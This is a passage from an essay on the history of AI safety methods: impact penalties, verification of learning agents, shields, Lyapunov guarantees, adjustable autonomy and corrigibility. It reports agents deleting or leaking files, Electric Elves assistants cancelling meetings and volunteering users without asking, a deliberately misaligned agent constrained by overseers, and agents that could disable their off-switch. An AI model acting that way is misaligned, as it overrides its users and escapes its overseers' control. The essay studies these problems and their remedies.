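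The work on baselines would probably have been the hardest part to derive from the 1994 paper. Weld and Etzioni measured harm against the starting state. In their setting the agent was the only cause of change, so the starting state was also the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. Their choice was therefore not naive in that setting, although Amodei and colleagues later called this baseline very naive.

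Weld and Etzioni's planner handles other people better than their definition does. Suppose that an agent in the sushi restaurant has a rule not to disturb "the sushi is on the belt". Under the definition of dont-disturb, the rule is broken as soon as the diner takes the dish, whoever is responsible, so an agent that followed it literally would have to stop the diner. The planner wouldn't, because it checks the rule only against the effects of the agent's own actions. This is close to stepwise inaction and, like stepwise inaction, it misses a vase that breaks two steps later. Weld and Etzioni didn't claim that their planner handled other people better, because they assumed there were no other agents. But someone who knew the planner in 2016 might have reached the stepwise baseline sooner.

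Weld and Etzioni had also seen the danger of interference, but they worried about agents whose designers tell them to police others. Krakovna and colleagues showed that a badly chosen baseline can lead an agent to police others even when nobody asked it to. The newer result is more surprising and more useful to somebody writing a reward function.

The 2018 and 2019 papers dropped the requirement to tidy up. Relative reachability in its simplest form depends on whether the agent *could* undo a change, so an agent that leaves every drawer open gets no penalty as long as it could close them. With the stepwise baseline, cleaning up never cancels an earlier penalty either. Under AUP, the agent may even be penalized twice, once for opening a drawer and again for closing it, if both actions affect its auxiliary goals. In these papers' tests, undoing one's own changes appears only as a fault, when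 the agent puts the vase back on the belt. Weld and Etzioni had a rule requiring cleanup and an exception that protected the goal, so their planner would have kept the vase off the belt.

The later impact penalties also dropped the strict ranking found in the 1994 rules. They use a single weight, β or λ, for both the lost manuscript and the open drawer. Most employers would give a new assistant some instructions that no deadline overrides and others that matter only if there is time, and the 1994 rules express both kinds directly.

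### The question returns to planning

In 2022, Klassen and colleagues took the newer question back to symbolic planning, starting almost exactly where Weld and Etzioni had stopped. In planning, a fluent is a fact that can change. They first defined a "fluent side effect" as any fact whose truth differs between the start and the end of a plan, although the goal didn't specify that difference.

This definition applies restore to every fact. If a designer wrote one restore rule for each fact that is true at the start and one for each that is false, the plan's violations of those rules would be exactly its fluent side effects. Both definitions make an exception for changes that the goal requires.

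The algorithm is new, however, and it removes the weakness that Weld and Etzioni reported in theirs. Klassen and colleagues add a bookkeeping step for each fact at the end of the plan. The step adds a penalty of 1 if the fact has changed and 0 if it hasn't, so a planner that minimizes the total penalty finds the plan with the fewest side effects. Because the planner handles the task and its side effects together, it won't pick an action with side effects when an equally good one without them exists. Klassen and colleagues relied on a 2009 technique for turning optional goals into penalties, and on fast planners that didn't exist in 1994.

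They then considered side effects that matter to other agents. A plan has a "goal side effect" if another agent could have achieved some goal before the plan but can't afterwards. It has a "policy side effect" if the other agent's own way of achieving the goal no longer works, even if a different way exists. Work on MDPs had mostly preserved the acting agent's own options. They explained that this can fail to protect others, because a tall robot can still reach something it puts on a high shelf when shorter agents can't.

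In their main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals won't cross oil. The truck can clean up to three squares. An ordinary plan changes 17 facts that the goal doesn't mention and blocks all three of the animals' goals. The plan that changes the fewest such facts changes 13 and still blocks all three goals, while the plan that protects goals blocks only one. In one of the other test problems, the ordinary plan blocks no goals and the plan with the fewest changes blocks one, so an agent can evidently change less and do more harm.

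The planner needed about half a second for the ordinary truck plan and 38 seconds for the one that protects the animals' goals. The designer also still has to list something by hand, in this case the goals that others might have. Weld and Etzioni had noted that an agent trying to help others would lack this information, and Klassen and colleagues assume that somebody provides it. They also acknowledge that their method is limited to cases where the other agents act only after the first has finished, and that the planner still needs a vocabulary rich enough to tell a broken vase from a whole one.

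### Impact penalties on larger systems

Results from gridworlds might not carry over to larger environments. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test with large, constantly changing worlds built on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow and die. The paper said relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in worlds like these. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli ran AUP on four SafeLife tasks with one randomly generated auxiliary reward. The agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects with modest overhead.

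Turner later came to doubt the reasoning behind this work. In a note on his web post *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, he calls it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals. He thinks reward shapes a network during training, and the trained network need not be trying to get reward at all. If so, adding an impact penalty to the reward may make careful behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee that the trained agent weighs its impact when it acts. The experiments still stand, since they measured what the agents did. But the argument that a penalty gives an agent an incentive to limit its impact applies best to agents that compute the penalty before choosing an action, as the full version of AUP did.

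The accident from 1994 is now common. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits in which AI agents damaged or leaked files. Deletions make up 39% of them, and some agents wiped entire drives or home directories. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. The study finds that neither users nor agents can reliably recognise what a command will do to the file system. This is a problem for both rules and penalties, because an agent has to predict an effect before it can check it against a rule or compare it with the result of doing nothing. Leaked passwords add another difficulty, because an agent could count the leak as irreversible only if its description of the world included what other people know.

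Recent tests of such agents have gone back to naming specific harms. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses a list of unintended behaviours, such as permanently removing a file. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, checks for specific harms such as deleting unrelated files. An outcome counts as unintended only if the user didn't ask for it and a careful, competent agent could have done the job without it. Applying that standard requires a person's judgment of what the user meant, and neither reachability nor random auxiliary goals provide that judgment.

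It is unclear whether any AI company trains its agents with an impact penalty, but at least one experiment has applied the idea to language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces AUP's auxiliary goals with scores from weaker overseers, penalises actions whose scores differ from those of a cautious default, and adjusts the strength of the penalty after each success or failure. On modified software-repair tasks, the overseers constrained a stronger agent that was deliberately misaligned, and in text-based games the method substantially reduced ethical violations. The automatic adjustment replaces the hand-tuned β and λ of the earlier work, but it requires somebody to notice when the agent has done harm.

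### How much of it was duplicated

After 2016, researchers repeated points that were already in print in 1994. They wrote that an agent given incomplete instructions may cause damage, that the damage can be measured against the starting state, that some goals require breaking things, and that an agent shouldn't take charge of what other people do. Some of these points were older still, since Weld and Etzioni credited forerunners of both their rules. Knowing the earlier work would have saved the later researchers perhaps a few weeks and improved the introductions to their papers.

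The central results after 2016 don't duplicate anything in the 1994 paper. In the gridworld with the box, a planner from 1994 would find the safe path at once if given the rule "never push a box into a corner". Krakovna and colleagues and Turner and colleagues wanted an agent that finds the safe path without the rule, and Weld and Etzioni had no method for that. Weld and Etzioni also didn't need to compare baselines, because only the agent acts in their world.

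Klassen and colleagues came closest to duplicating earlier work, because they used the same formalism as the 1994 paper. Their first definition is a special case of the 1994 one, which they could have used as it stood. But this definition takes up only a small part of their paper. They also found a better way to compute it, and they soon moved on to side effects on other agents. If they had known about the 1994 paper, they could have presented their algorithm as solving a problem that had been open for 28 years, and they would probably have gone on to the same questions.

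A better case for a real cost rests on the distinction between damage and mess. Researchers on impact penalties spent years choosing among baselines, and they treated an agent's undoing of its own changes mainly as a problem to eliminate. A reader of Weld and Etzioni would have known that users sometimes want changes undone, and could have added a gridworld in which the agent has to close a door behind it. The stepwise baseline, which did best in the gridworld tests, gives an agent no reason to close the door.

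## Proving that an agent stays safe while it learns

Weld and Etzioni's planner checks each action against the designer's rules while it builds a plan. If the agent later rewrites the plan itself, those checks no longer cover what it will do. Gordon, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, took up this problem in 2000 and presented her work as a reply to Weld and Etzioni's call to arms.

### A lander, two rovers and their plans

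Gordon's running example is a planetary mission similar to Pathfinder's on Mars. A far rover collects samples and data and hands them to an intermediary rover, which carries them to a lander that transmits data to Earth. Each machine has its own finite-state plan, a diagram of boxes and arrows like the disk-cleaning assistant's. The far rover is either COLLECTING or DELIVERING, the intermediary rover is RECEIVING or DELIVERING, and the lander is TRANSMITTING, PAUSING or RECEIVING. At each time step, every machine picks an action that its current state allows, observes what the others did, and follows the arrow whose condition matches all their actions. For example, the lander moves from TRANSMITTING to RECEIVING if it has just transmitted while the intermediary rover was receiving.

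The designer writes the constraints in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇). Gordon concentrated on two kinds of constraint. An Invariance property forbids something at all times, such as the intermediary rover delivering while the lander transmits:

> □ ¬(I-deliver ∧ L-transmit)

Without this rule, the lander might have to take in new data while sending old data to Earth. A Response property requires one event to be followed eventually by another. In the example, whenever the far rover delivers, the lander must eventually receive:

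> □ (F-deliver → ◇ L-receive)

To check such rules, a program combines the three plans into one joint plan, in which each state combines one state from each machine. It then searches every joint state the machines can reach from their starting states. This method, called model checking, confirmed both properties for Gordon's original plans. The joint plan has at most 12 states, but she thought most readers would find it difficult or impossible to check the properties by looking at the diagrams. Three machines with 45 states each have 91,125 joint states, and each additional machine of that size multiplies the number by 45.

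The agents learn by evolution. Before the mission, each agent starts with a population of random plans, changes them slightly at random and keeps the ones that perform well. Somebody verifies the best plan and repairs it if necessary. In the field, the agent keeps only one plan and makes one change to it at a time. Gordon stored each plan as a table with a row for every state and a column for every combination of actions, so a typical change overwrites one entry.

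### Safe and unsafe edits

Gordon's central argument is that an edit can't introduce a violation if it only removes action sequences from the set a plan allows, because a plan satisfies a property if every sequence in that set does. An agent can therefore delete an arrow, narrow the condition on an arrow or give up an action without checking anything, and every temporal-logic property that held before will still hold.

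This is true even if the deleted arrow was on the way from a trigger to its required response, because the deletion also removes every sequence that used the arrow, and the remaining sequences already satisfied the property. The weakness of the argument is that a plan that allows no sequences at all satisfies every property. Gordon therefore required the learner to check separately that its plan still allows at least one sequence, and was working on a fast way to do so.

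Suppose the lander's transmitter breaks. The lander can adapt by deleting "transmit" from the actions it may take in the TRANSMITTING state, so it can only pause there. Both mission rules are guaranteed to hold after this change, and confirming this doesn't require rebuilding the joint plan.

Adding something is riskier, because a new arrow may lead to a forbidden action or create a loop in which the machines cycle forever without giving a required response. Gordon also studied edits that move a condition from one arrow to another. One that she found especially useful makes an agent stay in its current state in circumstances where it used to move on. If there is only one plan, this edit preserves every Invariance property because the agent can't reach any state or action that was out of reach before. It can still break a Response property, since the agent might now stay where it is forever.

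When each machine has its own plan, an edit that keeps a machine in its current state can also break an Invariance property. In the original plans, if the far rover delivers while the intermediary rover receives and the lander transmits, the intermediary rover moves to DELIVERING and the lander to RECEIVING in the same step. Suppose the lander edits its plan to stay in TRANSMITTING instead, which looks cautious, and the intermediary rover's plan doesn't change. Gordon pointed out that the machines can then reach a joint state in which the intermediary rover is DELIVERING and the lander is still TRANSMITTING. The intermediary rover can only deliver in that state, and the lander is free to transmit, so they may do both at once and break the first mission rule.

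| Edit | All agents share one plan | Each agent has its own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an arrow or an allowed action, or narrow a condition | Preserves every property | Preserves every property |
| Move a condition to an existing arrow from the same state, or stay put | Preserves Invariance only | No guarantee |
| Add an arrow or widen a condition | No guarantee | No guarantee |

"No guarantee" means that the agent has to check the edit. Many of these edits are harmless.

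### Checking only what changed

Gordon's incremental methods speed up these checks by using what the agent knows it has just changed. The general method updates only the joint states that contain the altered entry, then searches forward from them, taking the altered action first. It skips everything earlier, which the edit can't have affected. For the properties in the example, it finds every new violation, but in the worst case it still has to search the whole joint plan.

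If all the agents share one plan and the edit only widens the condition on an existing arrow, the program doesn't need to search. Suppose the agent used to follow an arrow after action y and may now follow it after action z as well. For an Invariance property, the program only has to check whether z is forbidden. For a Response property, it rejects the edit if z is a trigger, because the new trigger would need its own response. It also rejects the edit if y was a response and z isn't, because y may have been the response to an earlier trigger in some sequence. This test never approves a harmful edit, but it may reject a harmless one, for instance when another response would have come later anyway.

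Gordon noticed that her test for Invariance properties resembles Weld and Etzioni's planner, which also checks only the effects of the action it is about to add. She had read their work closely, as well as Shoham and Tennenholtz's. She argued that designers can't foresee every social law that adapting agents will need, so she suggested combining such laws with re-checking after each change.

### The half-billion-fold speed-up

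Spears (formerly Gordon) told Muehlhauser in a 2014 interview that incremental checking had been up to half a billion times faster than rechecking the whole plan. She added that her test plans were tiny compared with those real agents would use.

The figure comes from experiments in the 2000 paper. Gordon generated random plans for three agents with 25 or 45 states each and made a random edit. She timed the methods on five Invariance and five Response properties, with six runs for each property. The average times for the larger plans, where the joint table has more than a million entries, were as follows.

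| Edit and property | Full check | Incremental check | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change, Invariance | 0.40 s | 0.0018 s | about 230 times |
| Any change, Response | 0.77 s | 0.093 s | about 8 times |
| Widened condition, Invariance | 0.21 s | 0.000002 s | about 100,000 times |
| Widened condition, Response, general method | 2,871 s | 2,424 s | about 1.2 times |
| Widened condition, Response, special test | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s | about 480 million times |

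Spears's claim therefore holds only for one kind of edit, one kind of property and one method. Half of that method's answers on the larger plans were false alarms. Gordon didn't think this mattered much, because an agent could use the method to try many edits and find an acceptable one in far less time than one full check takes.

The comparison also overstates the special test's advantage. The full check tracked down more than 12,500 violations in an average run, which takes a lot of time, whereas the special test only gives a yes or no. In the experiments with arbitrary changes, which happened to produce no violations, the full check of Response properties took only 0.77 seconds. The special test would still be about 130,000 times faster than that.

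The speed-ups of 8 and 230 are more relevant for an agent that has to cope with any edit. They might let a rover re-check its plan before its next move, but joint plans still grow exponentially with the number of agents. Gordon's methods also didn't cover plans with probabilities or rules with deadlines, such as "the lander must receive within ten minutes", and she left the repair of faulty plans to later research.

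### From proofs to monitors

Spears republished the results as *Assuring the Behavior of Adaptive Agents* (Spears, 2006), a chapter in a book on formal methods for agents. The chapter cites Weld and Etzioni, as well as Peter Turney's 1991 "Controlling super-intelligent machines", so Spears was aware of the worry about machines much more capable than people.

The people who built on her work mostly moved away from proofs about plans. After she gave a talk at NASA Ames around 2000, researchers there quickly followed up on it. They replaced her temporal-logic rules with properties from control theory, such as stability, and compared a running system's inputs and outputs with a reference model of how it should behave. In a later NASA project, they tried to keep damaged aircraft flyable. Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California kept the safety constraints but applied them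 to teams of people and agents, with plans that allow for uncertainty about the state of the world.

John Rushby's group at SRI began with model checking, as Gordon had, and later moved closer to the approach at NASA Ames. In *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, Rushby (2009) argued that the usual standards for aircraft software work in conservative fields, where people have long experience to draw on, but would probably work less well where innovation outruns that experience. He preferred a safety case, the kind of documented argument that Fox and Thomson recommended for medical software. According to Spears, his argument leads to a monitor that watches the system while it runs. His colleague Ashish Tiwari worked on verifying adaptive neural networks for the NASA aircraft project, years before most alignment researchers took an interest in network verification.

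By 2014 Spears had come to prefer statistical methods for learning and run-time checks for assurance. She had always found that formal methods and other logic-based approaches were "for computational reasons, difficult to scale up to complex real-world problems". She still wanted strict guarantees for some tasks, such as controlling an aircraft's wing so that it doesn't stall. Her ideal design was a simple physics-based controller with a separate monitor above it. She thought the most important open problem was how a system could repair itself after something goes wrong. Her views weaken any claim that alignment researchers missed a finished solution, since the person who knew the method best did not expect it to scale.

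### Guarantees that don't depend on the learner

Alignment researchers could more plausibly have used Perkins and Barto's work from 2002. Perkins and Barto discussed Gordon's approach and doubted that model checking would help with continuous problems, such as moving a robot arm, which have infinitely many possible states. They designed their own method for such problems, which lets the learner choose only among safe controllers.

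In their basic theorem, the energy-like quantity is called a Lyapunov function, L, and is positive everywhere outside a target region. Suppose that every action the agent may choose either takes it into the target region or lowers L by at least a fixed amount Δ. From a state s, the agent must then reach the target within

> ⌈L(s)/Δ⌉ steps,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If L starts at 10 and every action lowers it by at least 0.5, the agent arrives within 20 steps, even if it picks its actions at random. L also never rises above its starting value on the way, which keeps the system within known bounds. A second theorem covers systems with random disturbances, where the agent may only have some chance of lowering L at each step. Under suitable conditions it still reaches the target with probability 1, but nobody can say by when.

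Perkins and Barto tested this on a simulated robot arm with three joints. One agent could choose only among controllers that lower L. Another chose among five controllers, also designed with Lyapunov methods, some of which didn't always lower L. Without random disturbances, the restricted agent's average cost in early tests was 445, against 2,219 for the other agent. Its worst single test cost 2,412, against 244,510 for the other agent. After long training, the unrestricted agent did slightly better, with an average of 284 against 320. The guarantee therefore raised the final policy's cost by about 13% but prevented disasters while the agent was learning.

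These guarantees hold whatever the agent has learned, so the transfer argument doesn't apply here, at least not in its usual form, although someone still has to find the Lyapunov function L. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) later used Lyapunov functions to keep agents within limits on expected cost both during and after training.

Shielding applies the same principle to rules written in temporal logic. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues build a separate program, the shield, from the designer's rule and a simplified model of how the world may respond. The shield has to look ahead because an action can be harmless in itself and still make a later accident unavoidable.

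Suppose a rover is driving towards a cliff at one square per step, with two free squares ahead of it. Its top speed is two, and it can change its speed by at most one at each step. If it speeds up to two, it reaches the last square before the edge and hasn't yet broken the rule against falling. But on the next step it can only slow down to one, so it goes over. A shield would stop the rover from speeding up, but a filter that checked only its next position would allow it.

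The program that builds the shield works out which actions to allow by treating the problem as a game between the agent and its surroundings. It starts with all the states in which the rule holds. It then repeatedly removes any state from which the surroundings could force the agent out of the remaining states on the next step, whatever the agent does, until there are none left to remove. In the states that remain, the agent always has at least one safe action. The shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep the agent in these states. In the cliff example, the program removes the state in which the rover is at the edge with a speed of two, so the shield forbids the acceleration that leads there. If the ground may be slippery, the program calculates with the worst slide that the model allows.

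Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. Placed before the learner, it provides a list of safe actions at each step. Placed after the learner, it replaces only those actions that would lead to a violation. They also give conditions under which a learning algorithm that provably converges will still converge with a shield. In their simulated tasks, the shield prevented violations during learning, and the shielded agents often learned faster, presumably because they spent less time on mistakes. The guarantee holds only if the simplified model covers everything that can happen. For example, if the model leaves out the possibility that a cliff edge will crumble, the shield will let the rover drive too close to one that does.

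In 2000, Gordon noted in passing that a designer could use such a filter to enforce an Invariance property, by blocking the forbidden action at run time. She objected that nobody would then know whether the plan was still any good without that action. An agent trained without a shield and shielded afterwards has this problem, since it may keep trying the blocked action and never learn a better one. Alshiekh and colleagues avoid this by shielding the agent while it learns, so that it can find the best policy among those the shield allows. This is an advance on Gordon's position, and it came from researchers in formal verification who were already building shields for other kinds of system.

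*Follow the STARs* (2025) explains why it helps to keep the rule outside the policy. Methods that build it in must repeat the whole process whenever the objective, environment or reward changes, whereas a shield treats an existing policy as a black box. Researchers have since turned to shields that change. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with repairing the rules that a shield enforces while preserving liveness, the requirement that certain good things eventually happen. In 2000, Gordon and a colleague were already working on a related idea, applying her re-checking methods to supervisors, which are separate automata that control what another system may do. The aim was for the supervisor to adapt to changes in the system without losing the properties its designers cared about.

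### When an agent designs its successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked a more abstract question about change. They imagined an agent that acts only after proving that the action serves its goal. The agent wants to build a successor that works in the same way but may be more capable. It can't check each of the successor's future actions in advance, because it doesn't know what the successor will discover. It therefore needs a general reason to accept whatever the successor proves. An agent "tiles" if its standard for action lets it approve successors with the same standard.

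Suppose both agents use the same formal system T, and let b be some action. To approve the successor in general, the first agent has to prove in T, for every b, that if T proves b is safe then b really is safe. This seems like a modest thing to ask of somebody who already relies on T. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that for any statement φ,

> if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ.

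Let φ be the statement that a particular action is safe, and suppose the action is dangerous. If T proved the sentence the agent needs, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove that the dangerous action is safe. So if T proves only true statements, it can't prove the needed sentence for every action, a limit known as the Löbian obstacle.

The first agent can avoid this problem by using a stronger system, T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. It can then approve a successor that uses T. But that successor can approve only agents that use a still weaker system, so the system gets weaker with each generation, and a finite chain of such systems eventually ends. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described partial solutions but considered none of them fully satisfactory.

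Gordon's results don't help with this, although she also studied whether safety survives self-modification. Her agents edit tables that contain no proofs, and the model checker that checks the edits is a separate program that never changes. Gordon herself proved that deleting arrows is safe, using ordinary mathematics, and her proof covers any number of deletions in a row. No system has to prove its own soundness, so Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle. But the agent can't improve its own verifier, and every successor must be simple enough for that verifier to check. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were interested in successors too capable to be checked this way.

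For any system that people are likely to build soon, keeping the verifier fixed is probably better advice than anything in the tiling paper. But MIRI's mathematicians were working on a different question, and Gordon's paper contains no result they could have used to answer it. Her work does give a reason to doubt whether their problem was urgent.

### Proofs about neural networks

A shield leaves the network unexamined. Other researchers try to prove something about the network itself, usually that every input in a certain region produces an output in a permitted range. This is difficult because these networks commonly use units that are either off, giving zero, or on, passing their input through. A network with n such units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, and it behaves differently in each.

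In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues made a notable advance with *Reluplex*, a program for checking properties of neural networks. They applied it to experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network took five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and had 300 units that could each be on or off. One property they checked was that the network's score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold if the other aircraft is far away and much slower. There could be about 10⁹⁰ combinations of on and off units, but *Reluplex* avoids most of them by fixing a unit as on or off only when necessary. Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem of checking such properties is NP-complete, as is the problem of deriving useful social laws.

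Later programs calculate upper and lower bounds on each layer's outputs and divide the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose. This works for much larger networks if the property is narrow enough. By 2025 the problems in the field's annual competition ranged from the small aircraft networks to an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but the classifier's properties concern matters such as whether slightly altering a photograph's pixels can change its label. A large network with such a property may be easier to verify than a small network with a demanding one, so the number of parameters alone is a poor measure of progress in verification.

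These properties also cover much less than Gordon's. They describe what a network does with one input, whereas she proved properties of unlimited sequences of actions by several agents. A similar proof for a learned policy requires verifying the network together with a model of its surroundings, and small errors in the bounds can grow with every step. Researchers have done this for small controllers. Nobody has a comparable proof that a large language model acting as an agent will, for example, never delete a file its owner would want to keep.

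### What Gordon's work could have changed

Gordon's incremental methods depend on each edit changing only one entry in a readable table. A typical training step slightly changes nearly every number in a neural network, so the checker has no untouched part to skip. Earlier proofs can still be reused. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), Shubham Ugare and colleagues took the division into cases from one network's proof and used it to verify a slightly altered version, such as one with less precise numbers. This made verification two to four times faster on average. That is useful, but far smaller than the speed-ups Gordon got from her special tests, and the method owes more to recent network verifiers than to her work.

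Alignment researchers' neglect of the older work probably didn't delay shielding or network verification either. Verification researchers developed both, often for aircraft or other machinery, and they had access to the older ideas through their own field. Alignment researchers could have funded or joined this work sooner without having read Gordon.

The clearest overlap is with Perkins and Barto. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested letting an agent explore freely inside a region where even its worst action does limited harm, such as a small drone flying well above the ground. Perkins and Barto had published theorems for designing such agents 14 years earlier, along with experiments that showed the restriction's drawbacks. A reader with a control problem could have used these without changing them. Because Amodei and colleagues left them out, such a reader probably had to do some searching,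 and the suggestion looked less developed than it was.

Gordon's distinction between removing and adding permissions also works for learned agents if we apply it to the software around the network. Suppose a language model can act only through a fixed program that lists which commands it may give and in what order. Retraining the model changes which of the permitted sequences it chooses but doesn't add any, so a proof about the program still holds. Removing a command can't break the proof either, but adding one requires a new check. Most engineers would work this out for themselves. They would be less likely to guess that when several agents share a task, one can break a joint rule by staying in its current state. A developer who updates such agents separately could still learn this from the lander example.

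## When an agent should leave a decision to a person

Shields and verified plans work when the designer can write the rule down in advance. The disk-cleaning assistant can obey "never delete a file that isn't on tape", but no such rule settles whether the owner would miss draft.tex. The assistant could ask her, but that interrupts her, and if she is asleep, the disk may fill up before she answers. In the 1990s, researchers who worked on user interfaces and office software studied when asking the user is worth the trouble. Alignment researchers took up the same decision around 2015, but they worried that a capable agent might serve its objective better by preventing anyone from overruling it.

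### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. It was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Whenever a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability p that she wanted to schedule something. It could then fill in an appointment, ask her whether she wanted one, or do nothing.

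Horvitz chose between these by expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Each option has one value if the user wants the help and another if she doesn't. Suppose a designer settles on these:

| | She wants the help | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Acting is then worth p on average, asking is worth 0.6 + 0.2p, and doing nothing is worth 0.8 − 0.6p. The program should do nothing when p is below 25%, ask when it is between 25% and 75%, and act when it is above 75%. These thresholds depend on the circumstances. If the user is so busy that asking is worth 0.2 less, both thresholds move to 50% and the program has no reason to ask.

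LookOut's users could set the values or the thresholds. Horvitz also measured how long people read a message before scheduling anything, and had LookOut wait longer before making its offer when the message was long. When LookOut couldn't work out a date, it opened the calendar at the most likely week, because Horvitz preferred a program that does less and gets it right. If a user ignored its question, LookOut made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

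Interface designers still learn this method. Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, called Horvitz's paper "the foundational framework for proactive intelligent systems" in course slides from 2026.

### The Electric Elves

Ignoring LookOut's question did little harm because nobody else was waiting for the answer. Researchers at the University of Southern California faced a harder case in 2000 with their Electric Elves project, which gave each member of a research group a software assistant called Friday. Friday rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch, offered its user as a speaker and posted her location on a web page. It contacted her through her workstation, a handheld organiser or a mobile phone. Most often, it had to decide whether she would get to a meeting on time. She usually knew better than Friday did, but while it waited for her reply, her colleagues might already be waiting in the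 meeting room.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) uses the project as its main example to explain its method. In an early version, Friday learned two sets of rules from its user's past choices, one for what to do and another for when to hand her the decision. After handing over a decision, it waited indefinitely for her reply, and colleagues wasted their time in the meeting room. The researchers then let Friday decide alone if the user hadn't replied within five minutes. Tambe's Friday cancelled his meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples. It also volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. Another Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out, and one delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

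Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent needs a plan for what happens if nobody answers. They called such a plan a transfer-of-control strategy and wrote it as a string of letters. H(5)A means that the human has control for five minutes, after which the agent decides. The letter D stands for an action that buys time, such as moving the meeting back by a quarter of an hour. To compare strategies, they needed to estimate how good each party's decision would be, how likely a reply is at each moment, how much waiting costs, and what a delay costs and gains. For a strategy that asks the person and takes the decision back at time T,

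> value = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × (Q_H − W(t)) dt + (1 − ∫₀ᵀ P(t) dt) × (Q_A − W(T))

P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, and W(t) is the loss from waiting until then. Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, both assumed constant. The left part covers replies that arrive in time, and the right part covers the case where none does.

The agent should therefore take the decision back once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the person's judgment over its own. If the loss per minute doesn't grow and the person is always equally likely to reply in the next minute, an agent that was right to ask should wait indefinitely.

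In the office, however, the cost of waiting accelerated. Users took five minutes on average to answer at their desks and an hour on a handheld organiser. With these figures, Scerri and colleagues calculated the following values:

| Situation | Decide alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then take the decision back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in her office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 |
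| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 |

The enormous losses come from assuming that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, so they are not measurements. The ordering is more informative, and it shows that asking helps a lot when the user is likely to answer soon, but not at all when she is away and a roomful of people is waiting.

The new Friday used an MDP of 2,800 states to work out its strategy for each meeting. Scerri and colleagues gave a fourth delay of the same meeting an infinite penalty, which ruled out another series of 50 delays. They also assumed that any user who answered was right.

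Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. About half of most users' meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes by itself. In auctions for a speaker at the group's research meetings, the software chose the winner five times out of seven. It never repeated any of the four kinds of mistake, and most of the remaining errors were about as minor as handing over control a few minutes too early. The users belonged to the research group that built the system, so they were probably more patient than most people would be, but the trial still provides seven months of evidence about people who were busy, absent or annoyed.

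Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday treated them as late and moved the meeting. They also felt they had lost some privacy. *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) later drew lessons from the project about privacy, adjustable autonomy and social norms in offices.

Friday asked most often when rescheduling a meeting would be moderately disruptive. It could safely reschedule without asking when that would cause little disruption, or leave the meeting alone when rescheduling would be very disruptive.

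### Rules that override the calculation

Pynadath and Tambe wrote their 2001 reply to Weld and Etzioni while the Elves were in use. They argued that people who deal with agents want safety guarantees, possibly beyond what the agent's own idea of the best division of work provides. They therefore let users add rules that the agent must obey regardless of expected utility. The 2002 article describes four kinds of rules, which forbid a state, forbid an action in a state, require a state or require an action. The agent may only follow policies under which the probability of ever reaching a forbidden state is 0 and the probability of reaching a required state is 1.

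Some users forbade Friday to move any meeting to lunchtime. Others forbade it to decide alone in some situations, such as when they were in their office at the time of the meeting and knew they would answer. An algorithm works backwards from each forbidden state and also rules out any action that might lead there. The shields of 2017 use much the same backward calculation.

This was a real improvement on the 1994 paper, whose planner needed every action to have a predictable effect. But the rule requires a probability of exactly 0, so if every available action carries a tiny risk of reaching the forbidden state, no policy satisfies it. Like a shield's, the guarantee also depends on how accurate the designers' model is. In the Elves, the rules also made planning faster. When Scerri and colleagues combined ten rules from different users, the rules eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 states, and Friday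 found its policy 28% faster.

### Agents that could remove the off-switch

None of these agents could gain by preventing its user from switching it off. Friday could ask, wait, delay a meeting or announce whether its user would attend. Its designers had fixed these actions and the value of each outcome. Friday could act without permission, but none of its actions could take away its user's control.

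Alignment researchers considered agents capable enough to find such a way. An agent that is switched off achieves less of almost any goal, so it may have a reason to disable the switch even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite this default reason to resist.

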